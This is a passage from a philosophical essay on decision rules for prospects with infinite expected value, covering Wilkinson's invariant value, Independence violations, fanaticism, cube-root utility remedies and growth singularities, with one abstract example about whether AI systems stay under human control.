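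The form of invariant value that ranks all five cases also violates *Independence*, a standard principle of rational choice. Under this principle, if one option is better than another, it should remain better when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportions. In the example, a sure gain of 1 beats the even game, which is worth 0. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a person gets the option they chose or the 60 percent game. With 1 percent trimmed from each end, the mixture scores 9.9 with the even game and 5.4 with the sure gain. This gap grows without limit as we trim less, so the ranking reverses.

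Uncertainty about growth models is a mixture of this kind, so the ranking of two policies could depend on the probability of a scenario in which they make no difference. Wilkinson replies that no rule for these gambles can satisfy Independence without violating some other very plausible condition. This makes the violation easier to excuse, but it is still just as awkward for anyone who has to use the rule.

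The most important drawback concerns people alive today. Suppose that humanity has a 50 percent chance of surviving, that its future if it survives is the 60 percent game, and that extinction is worth 0. Raising the chance of survival to 51 percent improves the trimmed average by only 0.2 when we trim 1 percent from each end, but by 20 when we trim 0.01 percent, by 2,020 when we trim one part in a million, and by an infinite amount in the limit. In the limit, therefore, raising the chance of survival by even one part in a trillion outweighs any finite benefit to people alive today.

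Wilkinson finds this surprising but suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory has the same implication. The theory can therefore rank options that would otherwise go unranked, but its rankings are fanatical about the distant future. It supports longtermism more strongly than the finite arguments do, but for a reason that many longtermists would hesitate to accept.

### Changing the attitude to risk

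Wilkinson also describes, but does not adopt, a possible solution that gives extreme totals less weight. It applies a utility function to the total value of the future, so that each further unit of good adds less utility and each further unit of harm subtracts less. Unlike a bound on the utility of one person's consumption, this function applies to the whole world at once and needn't have a maximum.

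The function has to flatten quickly enough to keep the average finite. Wilkinson suggests a square root, but for the Aquila game the average square root of the total's size is still infinite, though only just. A cube root gives a finite average, which is 3 in the simplified game, so the 60 percent game has an expected utility of 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6. A sure gain of 0.22 has the same utility. Present benefits can therefore be weighed against the distant future again, and all five test cases have an answer.

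This remedy has disturbing effects in finite cases. If we measure value in lives, a sure loss of 100 lives has a utility of −4.6, while a 20 percent chance of losing 1,000 has an expected utility of −2. The gamble ranks higher under the cube root, although it loses 200 lives on average. Any function that limits the influence of both the best and the worst futures must lead to risk-averse choices about gains and risk-seeking choices about losses.

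Wilkinson raises other objections. The usual defence of such attitudes to risk is that people may decide for themselves how much risk to take, but here a moral theory would impose one attitude on everyone. It also seems backwards to choose an attitude because it makes the calculation converge, when we could consider simple choices in which our judgements are clear. There are also strong theoretical arguments for risk neutrality when value is a sum over people. Wilkinson concludes that invariant value makes this remedy unnecessary for the Aquila game, but that invariant value could also fail in a more complicated model of the future, which would renew the case for the remedy.

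### What applies to a growth singularity

Singular growth is usually an easier case than the Aquila game, because only the good side is infinite. In year 30 of the running example with an uncertain t*, the average keeps growing as we trim less, so invariant value doesn't give this prospect a finite value. But relative expectation can rank many of the options, including the policy that adds 1 to every outcome, without trimming.

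The rule remains fanatical about the chance of a singularity. Suppose one policy raises the probability of the hyperbolic curve from 1 to 2 percent, another gives a sure gain of 10, and every future without the curve is worth zero apart from that gain. In year 30, relative expectation favours raising the probability, because doing so adds infinite expected value. But the added value reaches 10 only if the calculation includes levels of A around 10^347, so with any believable ceiling on A, the sure gain is better in that year.

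If A measures the power of AI systems, and these systems do as much good under human control as harm without it, both tails are infinite, so the expected value is undefined and we need invariant value. In year 30, the prospect's invariant value is 0 if the chance of control is 50 percent, positive infinity at 51 percent and negative infinity at 49 percent. Evidence about control then matters more than anything the growth model predicts, but when the chance is close to 50 percent, a tiny error in that evidence could change the prospect from infinitely good to infinitely bad.

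Relative expectation and invariant value both require a finite value for every outcome, and Tarsney and Wilkinson's method requires one for every location. Until someone describes what happens after t*, these rules, like stochastic dominance, can't be used to compare bringing the explosion forward with doing nothing.
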